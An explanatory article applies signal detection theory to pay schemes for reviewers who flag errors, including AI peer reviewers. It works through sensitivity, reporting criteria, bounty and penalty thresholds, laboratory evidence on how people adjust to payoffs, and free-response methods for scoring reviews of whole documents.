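# Paying graders for each error they find: detection, false alarms and the design of reviewer pay

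## The four outcomes of checking, and the two ways to catch more errors

A per-error bounty is a payment to a reviewer for each reported mistake that someone else accepts as real. Software companies offer such bounties for security flaws, a few scientific projects offer them for errors in published papers, and firms that evaluate AI systems pay people to find faults in what the systems write. A reviewer can find more errors by looking harder and noticing mistakes they would otherwise have missed, or by reporting more of the places that already looked a little doubtful. Both produce more reports, but the second also produces more complaints about sound work. Psychologists distinguish the two with a standard method called signal detection theory.

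Suppose an AI system writes a technical document with 125 claims, 25 of them wrong, and a client pays an expert for each error found. The expert files 12 flags, where a flag is a report that a particular place in the document contains an error. A second expert checks the same document and files 24 flags.

Those 24 flags might consist of 22 real errors and 2 mistaken complaints, against 10 and 2 for the first expert. In that case, the second expert is clearly better at spotting errors. But the flags might instead consist of 16 real errors and 8 mistaken complaints. The second expert would then have found six more errors than the first, but objected to sound claims four times as often. The first expert could probably have produced much the same list by flagging a few more half-formed doubts. The second expert raises 24 flags and finds more real errors in both cases, so neither fact shows which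 case is true.

To separate the stories one has to count what happened to the sound claims as well as to the wrong ones. Each claim ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer flags the claim | Reviewer passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | hit | miss |
| Claim is sound | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of wrong claims that an expert flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the expert flags. The first expert has a hit rate of 10/25, or 0.40, and a false-alarm rate of 2/100, or 0.02. The other two cells add no information, because every unflagged wrong claim is a miss and every unflagged sound claim is a correct rejection.

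Evaluations of reviewers often measure how many errors they catch but not how many false alarms they raise. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 known errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak acknowledges that he did not measure false positives, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from a greater tendency to flag things as errors.

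*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) provides some of the missing data on false alarms. In its tests, AI reviewers also checked clean copies of papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and a panel judged their flags. For most systems, the panel found fewer than one flag in ten clearly false. But for flags about mathematics, pooled over the frontier systems, it judged 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

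These percentages are shares of the flags, though, while the false-alarm rate as used here is a share of the sound places. The two can move in opposite directions. With a more structured prompt on the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5's false flags fell from 12 to 9 and its total flags fell from 131 to 69. The false share of its flags rose from about 9% to 13%, but its false-alarm rate fell, because it raised fewer false flags on the same papers.

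### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory began with 1954 engineering work on detecting signals in noisy channels, and Green and Swets set out the early results in a 1966 textbook. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who has to decide from faint sounds and outlines whether someone is approaching. The theory assumes that all the evidence combines into a single number, which varies from one occasion to the next but is higher on average when someone is there.

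Each claim a reviewer checks leaves some impression of wrongness. Wrong claims leave a stronger impression on average, but a sound claim can look odd because its notation is unfamiliar, and a wrong one can look fine because it is smoothly written. A plot of how often each strength of impression occurs therefore has two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for sound claims and another, further to the right, for wrong claims. The reviewer picks a cut-off and flags every claim whose impression is stronger. The hit rate is the part of the wrong-claim curve beyond the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the sound-claim curve beyond it.

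Two quantities describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point halfway between the centres. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

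c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84, and about −2.05 for 0.02.

The formulas follow from placing the centre of the sound claims at 0, the centre of the wrong claims at d', and the cut-off at k. The share of sound claims beyond k then has a z of −k, and the share of wrong claims beyond k has a z of d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d', whatever the value of k. Adding the two and multiplying by −½ gives c, which equals k − d'/2, the distance from the halfway point to the cut-off. A reviewer with a positive c is conservative and demands strong evidence before flagging, while one with a negative c is liberal.

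The two stories about the second expert give different values of d' and c. The first expert has a d' of 1.80 and a c of 1.15. If the second expert's flags split into 16 real errors and 8 false alarms, d' is 1.76 and c is 0.52, so this expert is no better than the first at telling real errors from correct work, but flags more readily. If they split into 22 real errors and 2 false alarms, d' is 3.23 and c is 0.44, so the second expert is much more sensitive and also flags more readily. In real comparisons, reviewers usually differ in both d' and c, which is a reason to calculate them instead of guessing from the raw counts.

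The pattern is clearer when reviewers differ in only one respect. The table shows three such reviewers checking the same 125 claims, with expected counts rounded to whole numbers. The eager reviewer's rates come from Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example.

| | Cautious reviewer | Eager reviewer | Sharp reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Hit rate | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
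| False-alarm rate | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Errors caught, of 25 | 17 | 23 | 21 |
| False alarms, of 100 sound claims | 7 | 31 | 2 |
| Total flags | 24 | 54 | 23 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 71% | 43% | 91% |

The eager reviewer has the same sensitivity as the cautious one and catches six more errors, but also raises 24 more false alarms. The sharp reviewer has the same criterion as the cautious one but higher sensitivity, and catches four more errors while raising five fewer false alarms. Because the sharp reviewer files one flag fewer than the cautious one, a client who ranked the three by number of flags would put the sharp reviewer last.

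Radiologists had the same problem. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images once with a liberal criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a conservative criterion.

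Not all researchers measure the criterion from the same point, so a reader who compares criteria across papers needs to check the convention first. Landy measures it from the centre of the no-signal curve. In his example, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal, which gives a criterion of 0.385. Measured from the halfway point between the centres of the two curves, the same observer's c is about −0.20, which is mildly liberal.

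### What a given sensitivity allows

On a plot with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, a reviewer with a fixed d' can reach only the points on one curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the reviewer flags nothing, to the top right corner, where the reviewer flags everything. The higher the d', the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the reviewer would catch every error with no false alarms. With a d' of 0, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the reviewer flags sound and wrong claims at the same rate.

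A reviewer's sensitivity determines which curve they are on, and their criterion sets their position along it. The cautious and eager reviewers are at different points on the same curve, and the sharp reviewer is on a higher one. A change in pay may move a reviewer along the curve, to a higher curve, or both.

The area under the curve is the probability that the reviewer, shown one wrong claim and one sound claim side by side, would pick out the wrong one. This probability is 92% for a d' of 2 and about 98% for a d' of 3.

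When the hit rate changes, the most useful clue to the cause is therefore whether the false-alarm rate rises or falls. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain this for people who detect less as time passes. False alarms rise as hits fall if people have lost sensitivity, but fall along with hits if they have become more conservative. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a bounty that raises the hit rate. If false alarms do not rise, detection must have improved. If they do rise, a liberal shift alone could be the cause, and the formulas are needed to determine whether detection also improved. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that this clue is lost when false alarms start close to zero, because they have no room to fall.

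d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful and cannot be tested with plain yes-or-no answers. If the spreads differ, a payment that changes only the reviewers' readiness to flag can also change the measured d'. An experimenter can guard against this by asking reviewers to rate their confidence, which yields several points on the ROC curve for each reviewer.

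A reviewer with no false alarms has a false-alarm rate of 0, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before dividing. A reviewer who flags none of 100 sound claims then has a rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.005. With so few false alarms, one more or less changes d' noticeably, so small differences in d' are not very reliable.

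### Why the question presses in expert work

The client in the example would need to know which claims are wrong, and in expert work nobody knows that beforehand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints written by an internal AI model, and within a day or so it withdrew three of them for errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 other manuscripts. OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, but independent mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and the significance of the results.

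Human checking of this kind is slow even when a human wrote the work. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, and still could not certify the whole proof.

Errors in such work also tend to be few and hard to confirm. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof attempt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes 16 of those proofs, from three AI systems. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 distinct errors, an average of fewer than two each. (The example above uses 25 errors to keep the arithmetic simple.) Checking a flag on a proof like these takes another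 specialist, so each false alarm uses time that specialist could have spent reviewing.

### Four ways to pay

A flat fee pays the reviewer the same amount whatever they report. A per-error bounty pays for each flag that an adjudicator, who decides whether a flag counts, accepts as real. A client can add a penalty to the bounty, deducting money for each flag the adjudicator rejects. A threshold bonus is a single payment for reaching a stated level of performance.

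Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, used the last of these in a proofreading experiment. They inserted 20 typos into short articles, paid online workers a base of $0.50, and offered some of them a further $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Their main outcome was the number of true typos found, which counts hits but not false corrections.

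How much each reviewer earns depends heavily on the pay scheme. With a bounty of $10 per error found and an adjudicator who never errs, the cautious reviewer in the table earns $170, the sharp one $210 and the eager one, who raised 31 false alarms, $230. Deducting $5 for each rejected flag changes these earnings to $135, $200 and $75. A bonus for finding 75% of the errors goes to the sharp and eager reviewers but not to the cautious one, who found 17 of 25. Under a flat fee, all three earn the same.

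These calculations assume that reviewers' habits stay fixed, but paying by results is meant to change them. A reviewer who learns that accepted flags earn $10 and rejected ones cost nothing has a reason to lower the criterion. How far to lower it to earn the most depends on the payments and on how common errors are.

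## How pay sets the threshold for reporting an error

Whether it pays a reviewer to report a step in a proof depends on how likely the step seems to be wrong and on four amounts, one for each outcome of checking. The reviewer gains V_H from a hit and V_CR from a correct rejection, and loses C_M from a miss and C_FA from a false alarm, with both costs written as positive numbers. Under a plain per-error bounty, only V_H is nonzero.

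The amounts need not be money. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of a commuter who looks out of the window and decides whether to cycle or drive. Cycling on a rainy day is a miss, and driving on a dry one is a false alarm. A reviewer who hates being caught criticizing sound work has a high C_FA, whatever penalty the contract sets for false alarms.

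### The optimal criterion

Suppose the reviewer puts the probability that a particular step is wrong at P. Flagging the step yields P × V_H − (1 − P) × C_FA on average, and passing it yields (1 − P) × V_CR − P × C_M. Flagging yields more when

P × (V_H + C_M) > (1 − P) × (V_CR + C_FA)

A reviewer who flags a wrong step earns the bounty and avoids the penalty for missing it, so the two amounts affect the decision to flag only through their sum. Deducting $10 for each missed error therefore has the same effect on that decision as raising the bounty by $10.

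P depends on how suspicious the step looks and on the prevalence of errors, written p, which is the share of checked steps that really are wrong. The likelihood ratio measures the suspicion: it is how many times more often an impression of that strength comes from a wrong step than from a sound one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

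P/(1 − P) = [p/(1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

Substituting this into the inequality gives the smallest likelihood ratio at which flagging pays, written β* and pronounced "beta star":

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

With the two bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory, each likelihood ratio corresponds to one position on the scale of evidence. If sound steps centre on 0 and wrong steps on d', the ratio at position k is e^(d'k − d'²/2). Setting this equal to β* and taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

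k* = d'/2 + (ln β*)/d'

The second term, (ln β*)/d', is the optimal value of the criterion c. When β* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the cut-off is halfway between the centres. Rare errors and heavy penalties raise β* and move the cut-off to the right, so the reviewer flags fewer steps, while a large bounty moves it to the left. These shifts are larger when d' is low, because a reviewer who can tell little from the step itself has to rely more on how common errors are and on the bounty and penalty.

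Setting the derivative of expected reward to zero gives the same cut-off, as *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* does to benchmark the choices of laboratory animals. On a graph, this means multiplying the height of each curve by how often that kind of case occurs and by the reward at stake, then putting the cut-off where the two rescaled curves cross.

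In Decidables' interactive tutorial *Bias and Incentive*, the player earns $90 per hit and $10 per correct rejection, and loses $90 per miss and $10 per false alarm. If a signal appears on half the trials, β* is 20/180, or 1/9, and the player should report a signal whenever the probability that one is present exceeds 10%. Swapping the large and small amounts raises β* to 9 and the threshold to 90%. The swap moves the player along the ROC curve and leaves d' unchanged.

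### A bounty with a penalty

With a bounty b and a penalty f for each rejected flag, V_H is b, C_FA is f and the other two amounts are zero. Flagging then pays when P × b is at least (1 − P) × f, which rearranges to

P ≥ f/(b + f)

A grader raises their expected pay by reporting a step when P, the probability that the step is an error, exceeds the penalty divided by the sum of the bounty and the penalty. This reporting threshold is zero with no penalty and 50% when the penalty equals the bounty. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so a $20 bounty with a $5 penalty gives the same 20% threshold as a $200 bounty with a $50 penalty. Prevalence and d' don't appear in the formula because they already affect P. For example, the same odd-looking step deserves a lower P in a document where errors are rare.

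Suppose a document has 40 checkable steps, of which 2 are wrong, so p is 0.05 and sound steps outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. The reviewer's d' is 1.5, the client pays $20 per confirmed error, and the adjudicator never makes a mistake. β* is then 19 × f/20. With a penalty f of $5, β* is 4.75, whose logarithm is 1.56. Dividing by 1.5 and adding 0.75 gives a cut-off of 1.79 standard deviations above the average sound step. A reviewer who uses this cut-off reports about 4% of sound steps and 39% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for four penalties, as averages per document.

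| Penalty | Reporting threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 2 | False alarms, of 38 | Confirmed share | Reviewer's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 64% | $1.97 |
| $5 | 20% | 39% | 4% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 36% | $8.46 |
| $1 | 4.8% | 78% | 24% | 1.6 | 9.0 | 15% | $22.33 |
| $0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2 | 38 | 5% | $40.00 |

When the penalty for a false alarm equals the bounty for finding an error, a reviewer gains on average from flagging a step only if it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. In this document, a typical wrong step has a likelihood ratio of about 3, which against odds of 19 to 1 makes it only 14% likely to be wrong. As a result, the reviewer files no flags at all on about 69% of such documents and finds one error in nine.

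When the penalty equals the bounty, the reviewer's best criterion is ln[(1 − p)/p]/d'. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the same criterion for maximising the proportion of correct answers, so the equal penalty also rewards plain accuracy. A reviewer who passes all 40 steps unread is right about 38 of them, while one who uses the evidence in the best possible way averages only 38.1. Reading the document therefore earns the reviewer about $2 more than ignoring it, a poor return on the effort.

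An equal penalty would suppress fewer reports if errors were more common or easier to detect. If half the steps were wrong, β* would be 1, and the same reviewer would catch 77% of errors while flagging 23% of sound steps. If errors stayed rare but d' were 3, the reviewer would catch 70% of them and flag fewer than 1% of sound steps. An equal penalty therefore suits a reviewer who can usually be sure, as with misspelt words, but it leads one who can seldom be more than suspicious to report almost nothing.

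As the penalty falls, reviewers detect more errors, but each additional detection comes with more false alarms. Lowering the penalty from $20 to $5 adds about half a detected error and a little over one false alarm per document, while lowering it from $5 to $1 adds 0.8 of a detected error and more than seven false alarms. At $1, the reporting threshold is slightly below the prevalence, so the reviewer should flag even a step that gives no evidence either way. With no penalty, the reviewer earns $40 for flagging every step without reading any, although in practice the time it takes to write a report acts as a small penalty.

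The share of flags that are confirmed is always higher than the reporting threshold, as long as the threshold is below 100%. With a $5 penalty, a flag is worth filing if it has at least a 20% chance of being right, but the average flag is right 36% of the time, because some steps look much more likely to be wrong than the threshold requires. A client who wants 80% of flags confirmed can therefore set the threshold somewhat below 80%.

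All this assumes that the reviewer knows how common errors are. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people choose poor criteria because they misjudge the base rate, the payoffs or the similarity between the things they must tell apart. For example, if the reviewer with the $5 penalty believes that 10% of steps are wrong when only 5% are, the hit rate rises to 58%, but false alarms rise from 1.4 to 3.7 per document and earnings fall from $8.46 to about $4.60.

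### How far people follow the formula

Green and Swets reported in their textbook that people do not move their criterion far enough towards the optimal one. Psychologists call this conservatism, meaning that the criterion stays too close to the halfway point. The term is confusing because it has nothing to do with a conservative criterion, and observers who should flag freely can show it as well as those who should flag rarely.

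Later experiments found the same thing with different tasks. In 1981, Healy and Kubovy showed people numbers that stood for heights and asked whether each height belonged to a man or a woman. They varied the share of men and women, the payment for each kind of correct answer, or both. Participants moved their cut-offs in the right direction each time but not far enough, and they fell further short when the payments changed than when the shares did.

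In the largest recent test of this gap, *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people recruited online two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and asked them to pick the one with more dots. On some trials, a cue offered 3 points for a correct answer on one side and 1 point on the other. On others, a cue described one side as three times as likely to be correct. The best response to both cues is the same, because a 3:1 payoff and 3:1 odds give the same β*.

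Participants adjusted more fully to unequal odds than to unequal points. For unequal points, the median criterion moved 0.19 to 0.30 from the centre, roughly a third of the shift of about 0.7 that their own sensitivity called for. For unequal odds, it moved 0.55 to 0.75, roughly three quarters of the optimal shift of about 0.8 to 0.95. The odds cues were right only 66% of the time, so participants may not have fallen short of the optimum for the true odds. But Zheng and colleagues had told them the odds were 3:1 and gave no feedback from which they could have learned otherwise.

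Shifting the criterion also lowered the measured d', though less when points shifted it than when odds did. Zheng and colleagues explain this by a cut-off that varies from trial to trial, so observers sometimes accept weak evidence and sometimes reject strong evidence. If reviewers behave the same way, a new payment rule could appear to make them slightly worse at spotting errors when it had only moved them to a less steady cut-off.

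Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, tested far fewer people for much longer. Ten observers, three of whom also wrote the paper, judged whether a faint striped pattern tilted left or right. The researchers first adjusted the tilt so that each observer had a d' of about 1. Each observer then did seven sessions of 700 trials, and the researchers excluded the first 100 trials of each session from the analysis. The chance of a right tilt was 25%, 50% or 75%. Correct answers earned either 3 points for both directions, or 4 for one and 2 for the other. Observers knew the probabilities and points, and got feedback after every trial.

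Eight of the ten observers shifted their thresholds too little for both the odds and the points. Of those eight, five fell significantly shorter for the points than for the odds, and one did the reverse, but the group as a whole showed no significant difference between the two. The weaker response to money is therefore less clear in this small, highly practised group than among the online participants. One observer consistently shifted the threshold the wrong way.

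### Why people shift too little

People may stop adjusting their cut-offs before they reach the optimum because they lose little by doing so. Busemeyer and Myung argued in 1992 that people adjust by trial and error, and each adjustment adds less to their earnings near the optimum, where the curve of earnings against cut-off flattens out. Psychologists call this the flat-maximum explanation.

For the reviewer with the $5 penalty, pay changes little near the best cut-off. That cut-off, 1.79, earns $8.46 per document, while cut-offs of 1.6 and 2.0 both earn about $8.00, or 5% less. But at 1.6 the reviewer catches 46% of the errors and raises 2.1 false alarms per document, and at 2.0 the reviewer catches 31% and raises 0.9. The client would notice that difference even though it would barely affect the reviewer's monthly pay.

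If the explanation is right, people should do better where the curve is steeper. Eight observers sorted dots by their position on a screen for one to three cents per correct answer. They came closer to the best cut-off when d' was 2.16, where the curve is steep, than when it was 1.

Larger stakes should help too, since they stretch the whole curve upwards without changing the optimum. Garcia, Rafaï and Massoni (2017), in *Information Order Shifts Criterion Placement in Perceptual Decisions*, tested this with 58 students, who decided 288 times which of two circles held more dots. Being right rather than wrong was worth 3 points on one side and 1 on the other in one version, and 30 and 10 in another. Both versions give a β* of 1/3, and the students came closer to it with the larger amounts (p = 0.034). Garcia and colleagues note that Bohil and Maddox (2003) found a similar effect when they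 multiplied all the payoffs by a constant. Each person in that experiment made 1,920 decisions, and the payoffs changed only every 120 decisions. The formula f/(b + f) gives the same threshold for $20 with a $5 penalty as for $200 with a $50 penalty, but people may respond more fully to the larger amounts.

Maddox and Bohil proposed another explanation in 1998, that people value accuracy as well as money. When one kind of correct answer pays more than the other, the cut-off that earns the most money gives more wrong answers than the most accurate cut-off, and people settle between the two. When the pay is equal but one answer is correct more often, the same cut-off maximises both money and accuracy. This would explain why people adjust their cut-off more fully to the odds than to pay.

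The two explanations lead to different predictions for reviewers of mostly sound work. With a $1 penalty, the rarity of errors raises the cut-off that maximises earnings, and the generous bounty lowers it by about the same amount, so it ends up at 0.72, close to the halfway point of 0.75. A reviewer whose only fault is to move too little from the halfway point would therefore be very close to the optimum, and would flag about a quarter of sound steps. A reviewer who also cares about being right would flag far fewer steps than would maximise earnings, because the cut-off that maximises accuracy is 2.71.

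Locke and colleagues ran two conditions of this kind, in which the rarer tilt, with a 25% chance, paid twice as much as the common one. Most observers stayed between the halfway point and the money-maximising cut-off, so they reported the rare tilt too often. Three went past the money-maximising cut-off towards accuracy and reported the rare tilt too seldom. A reluctance to move cannot explain those three, and Locke and colleagues think a mixture of the two motives fits best. They also consider that people may overrate their own d'. Because the optimal shift is (ln β*)/d', an observer who overrates d' will shift too little, but this alone would not produce a difference between odds and money.

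### What partial adjustment would do to a bounty

The laboratory results suggest that a penalty changes reviewers' behaviour less than the formula implies. Suppose that the reviewer of the 40-step document moves the threshold by three quarters of the formula's adjustment for the rarity of errors and one third of its adjustment for pay, roughly as the online participants did.

| Penalty | Full adjustment: hit rate and false-alarm rate | Partial adjustment: hit rate and false-alarm rate |
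|---|---|---|
| $20 | 11% and 0.3% | 24% and 1.3% |
| $5 | 39% and 4% | 34% and 3% |
| $1 | 78% and 24% | 48% and 6% |

These figures are a crude extrapolation. The experiments used odds and payoffs of 3 to 1, but the example has odds of 19 to 1 and payoffs of up to 20 to 1. The calculation also adds the two shifts, and adding them did not predict the behaviour of four of the ten observers in the striped-pattern experiment. People judging dots in a fraction of a second may also respond to pay quite differently from a mathematician who can think about a step for an hour. The calculation cannot be used for a penalty of zero, where the logarithm is infinite.

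Still, the direction is probably right. With a penalty equal to the bounty, reviewers would flag more than the formula implies, at least at first, because they would underestimate how rare errors are. With the partial adjustment in the table, they would also lose about 60 cents on the average document, whereas passing everything would cost them nothing. Reviewers who noticed this would presumably flag less or stop taking the work. A small penalty would produce fewer false alarms than the formula implies.

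Clients who want reviewers to follow the payments more closely could try, among other things, showing the payments last. Garcia and colleagues varied the order in which students saw the dots and the payoffs. The average β was 0.95 when the payoffs came first and 0.86 when they came last. Since the two circles were equally likely to hold more dots, each β translates into a probability. To earn the most, the students should have chosen the better-paid circle whenever its chance of being correct was at least 25%. They chose as if they needed about 49% when they saw the payoffs first and about 46% when they saw them last. Showing the payoffs last therefore helped, but the improvement was tiny compared with the gap that remained, and discrimination was slightly lower (0.95 against 1.02, p = 0.069).

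Zheng and colleagues made the same comparison with several times as many people. Their participants also shifted their thresholds a little further when the points appeared after the dots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). Printing the bounty and penalty beside the button that submits a flag costs nothing, but it is unlikely to help much.

Feedback has worked better. Garcia and colleagues cite experiments by Maddox, Bohil and others in which people moved closer to the optimum after seeing the choices of an ideal decision-maker or of the best performer in an earlier session. Both kinds of feedback require someone to know the best decision already, which is possible with planted errors but not with new work.

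### Pay and stated confidence

A client could avoid partial adjustment by asking the reviewer for the probability that each step is wrong and then applying a threshold. For this to work, the probabilities must reflect the evidence and the prevalence of errors but not the pay, because a bounty makes flagging a step more worthwhile without making the step more likely to be wrong.

Locke and colleagues tested whether pay affects people's confidence in their judgments. After each judgment of tilt, the observer also reported high or low confidence in being correct, and this rating earned nothing. Ideally, confidence would depend on the odds and not on the points, but no observer fully fitted this pattern. Most either let the points raise their confidence in the better-paid answer or ignored both the odds and the points. One observer's confidence followed only the odds, but changed with them less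 than it should have. The Psychonomic Society's *Do bounties make you more confident about how you perceive the world?* describes that observer as optimal, and illustrates the other patterns with an airport baggage screener who earns a bonus for flagging bags. Locke and colleagues' own example is a radiologist who receives kickbacks from an imaging centre for recommending more scans, and who may become more confident that the patient is ill.

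In three experiments, *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* found that people gave the prior odds too little weight when choosing an answer, but came closer to the right weight when reporting their confidence in it. Asking reviewers for probabilities might therefore help them take account of how rare errors are. But a reviewer who earns a bounty on every flag above the client's threshold gains by overstating the probability, an incentive that the observers in the striped-pattern experiment did not have.

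## Measuring detection when a document holds many possible errors

The examples so far divided each document into a fixed number of claims or steps and treated each one as a yes-or-no question. Real reviewers receive a whole proof or report and mark whatever looks wrong. Because there is no fixed list of places where they could have objected, we can't count the sound places they left unmarked.

The number of sound items in the document is the denominator of the false-alarm rate, so d' depends on it. Suppose a reviewer finds 17 of the 25 errors in a document and raises 7 mistaken flags. If the client counts 100 sound claims, d' is 1.94 and c is 0.50. If the client instead counts 400 sound sentences, the same review gives a d' of 2.58 and a c of 0.82. With 2,000 sound words and symbols, d' is 3.16 and c is 1.11.

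Radiologists looking for tumours have the same difficulty, since a scan has no fixed number of healthy places. *Chapter 3 Empirical plots from FROC data*, from an online textbook by the medical physicist Dev Chakraborty, calls it naive to estimate this number by dividing the area of the image by the area of a typical tumour. Tumours vary in size, some regions are more likely than others to contain one, and radiologists don't look equally hard everywhere. Similarly, a mathematician may spend an hour on one inequality and a few seconds on the definitions.

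A client could instead ask for one verdict per document, which makes the cases easy to count, but a correct verdict can hide mistakes. Suppose a proof has a sign error in its second lemma, and the reviewer passes that lemma and objects to a sound step in the fifth. The correct verdict that the proof is faulty counts as a hit, although the reviewer made two mistakes. Chakraborty's history of the field describes a radiologist who misses a cancer, marks healthy tissue on the same image and is right for the wrong reason. A single verdict also treats a reviewer who finds one error the same as a reviewer who finds five, while a per-error bounty pays them very differently.

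### Free-response analysis

The method that avoids both problems began in hearing research. In 1961 Egan and colleagues asked listeners to press a button whenever they heard a brief tone against noise, without telling them how many tones there would be or when. Egan called the task "free-response". *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis* (Chakraborty, 2013) describes the version used in radiology, in which the reader marks as many suspicious regions as seem worth reporting and rates each one. A mark counts as correct only if it is close enough to a real lesion (an abnormality such as a tumour).

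Two ratios then describe a reviewer of documents:

hit rate = errors correctly located / all errors

false flags per document = flags that match no error / all documents

The second ratio replaces the false-alarm rate. It can be calculated without counting the places that contain no error, and it has no upper limit, because a reviewer can raise any number of mistaken flags on one document. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots the hit rate against this ratio. To draw the curve, the researcher first counts only the flags in which the reviewer was most confident, then adds the less confident ones level by level. Each level gives one point on the curve.

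Suppose a reviewer checks 20 documents and labels each flag as sure, probable or doubtful. Ten of the documents are clean, and the other 10 contain 20 errors in total.

| Flags counted | Errors located, of 20 | False flags | Hit rate | False flags per document | Clean documents with a false flag, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 8 | 1 | 40% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sure and probable | 12 | 4 | 60% | 0.20 | 1 |
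| All | 14 | 16 | 70% | 0.80 | 6 |

Suppose the reviewer files only the sure and probable flags for a flat fee, and adds the doubtful ones when a bounty pays for each error. Under the bounty, the reviewer finds two more errors and raises 12 more false flags, but the curve doesn't move. At 0.20 false flags per document, the hit rate is 60% under both kinds of pay. If the bounty had made the reviewer read more carefully, the hit rate at 0.20 would have risen, perhaps to 75%. Comparing hit rates at the same number of false flags per document therefore serves the same purpose as comparing d' in the yes-or-no model.

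The area under the FROC curve is a bad summary of it. Including the doubtful flags raises the area from 0.085 to 0.475, because the curve then extends further to the right. A perfect reviewer, who finds every error and raises no false flags, has an area of 0. Chakraborty checked this on 20 combinations of reader and imaging method and found a weak negative correlation between the FROC area and the area under the ordinary ROC curve.

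His alternative, the AFROC curve, keeps the hit rate on the vertical axis and puts the share of clean documents with at least one false flag on the horizontal axis. That share cannot exceed 1, and a straight line joins the last observed point to the top right corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen error is rated higher than the highest-rated flag on a randomly chosen clean document. Unflagged errors and clean documents with no flags both get the lowest rating, and ties count as half.

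The example has 20 errors and 10 clean documents, which gives 200 pairs of one error and one clean document. An error earns one point for each clean document it beats and half a point for each tie. The 8 sure errors beat all 10 clean documents, for 80 points. The 4 probable errors each beat 9 and tie with one, for 38. The 2 doubtful errors each beat 4 and tie with 5, for 13. The 6 missed errors each tie with the 4 unflagged documents, for 12. The total is 143, so the area is 143/200 = 0.715. The doubtful flags lower the area, which would be 0.77 without them. They located 2 of the 8 remaining errors but hit 5 of the 9 previously unflagged clean documents. The area still depends on how much the reviewer chooses to report, so it helps to look at the curve as well.

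Chakraborty's method, known as JAFROC, adds the jackknife, in which the researcher drops one document, recalculates the area, puts the document back and does the same with the next. Dropping the clean document with the probable false flag raises the area from 0.715 to 0.739, and dropping one of the unflagged clean documents lowers it to 0.70. If the areas vary a lot, the result depends heavily on which documents were in the sample, and a small difference between two pay schemes could easily be due to chance.

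The AFROC curve needs documents without errors, and some fields have few. *Extracolonic findings*, which tested readers of low-dose CT scans, had so few normal cases in one of its two analyses that it counted false marks on all the cases instead. First Proof would have the same problem, since only 3 of the 16 proofs that referees examined were correct.

### How many places look suspicious

With no penalty, the reviewer of the 40-step document earned most by flagging everything. *Chapter 2 The FROC paradigm and visual search*, from the same textbook, gives a similar example, in which an observer looking for the sun behind thick cloud will "fill up" the sky with wrong marks if they carry no penalty.

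Chakraborty's 1989 model similarly predicted that the number of false marks would grow without limit as radiologists lowered their cut-off, but this did not fit real data. He now assumes that each image has a finite number of regions that look at all suspicious to a given reader, sometimes none, and that the reader stops after marking them all.

It is unclear which picture suits paid reviewers. An expert who cares about being right will probably stop when the suspicious places run out, while someone working only for the money can flag steps that don't look suspicious. The later model separates how many places catch the reviewer's attention from which of those the reviewer reports, and a bounty might change either or both. Reading more slowly should change the number of places noticed. But the researcher never sees the places that a reviewer considered and left unmarked, unless they were real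 errors.

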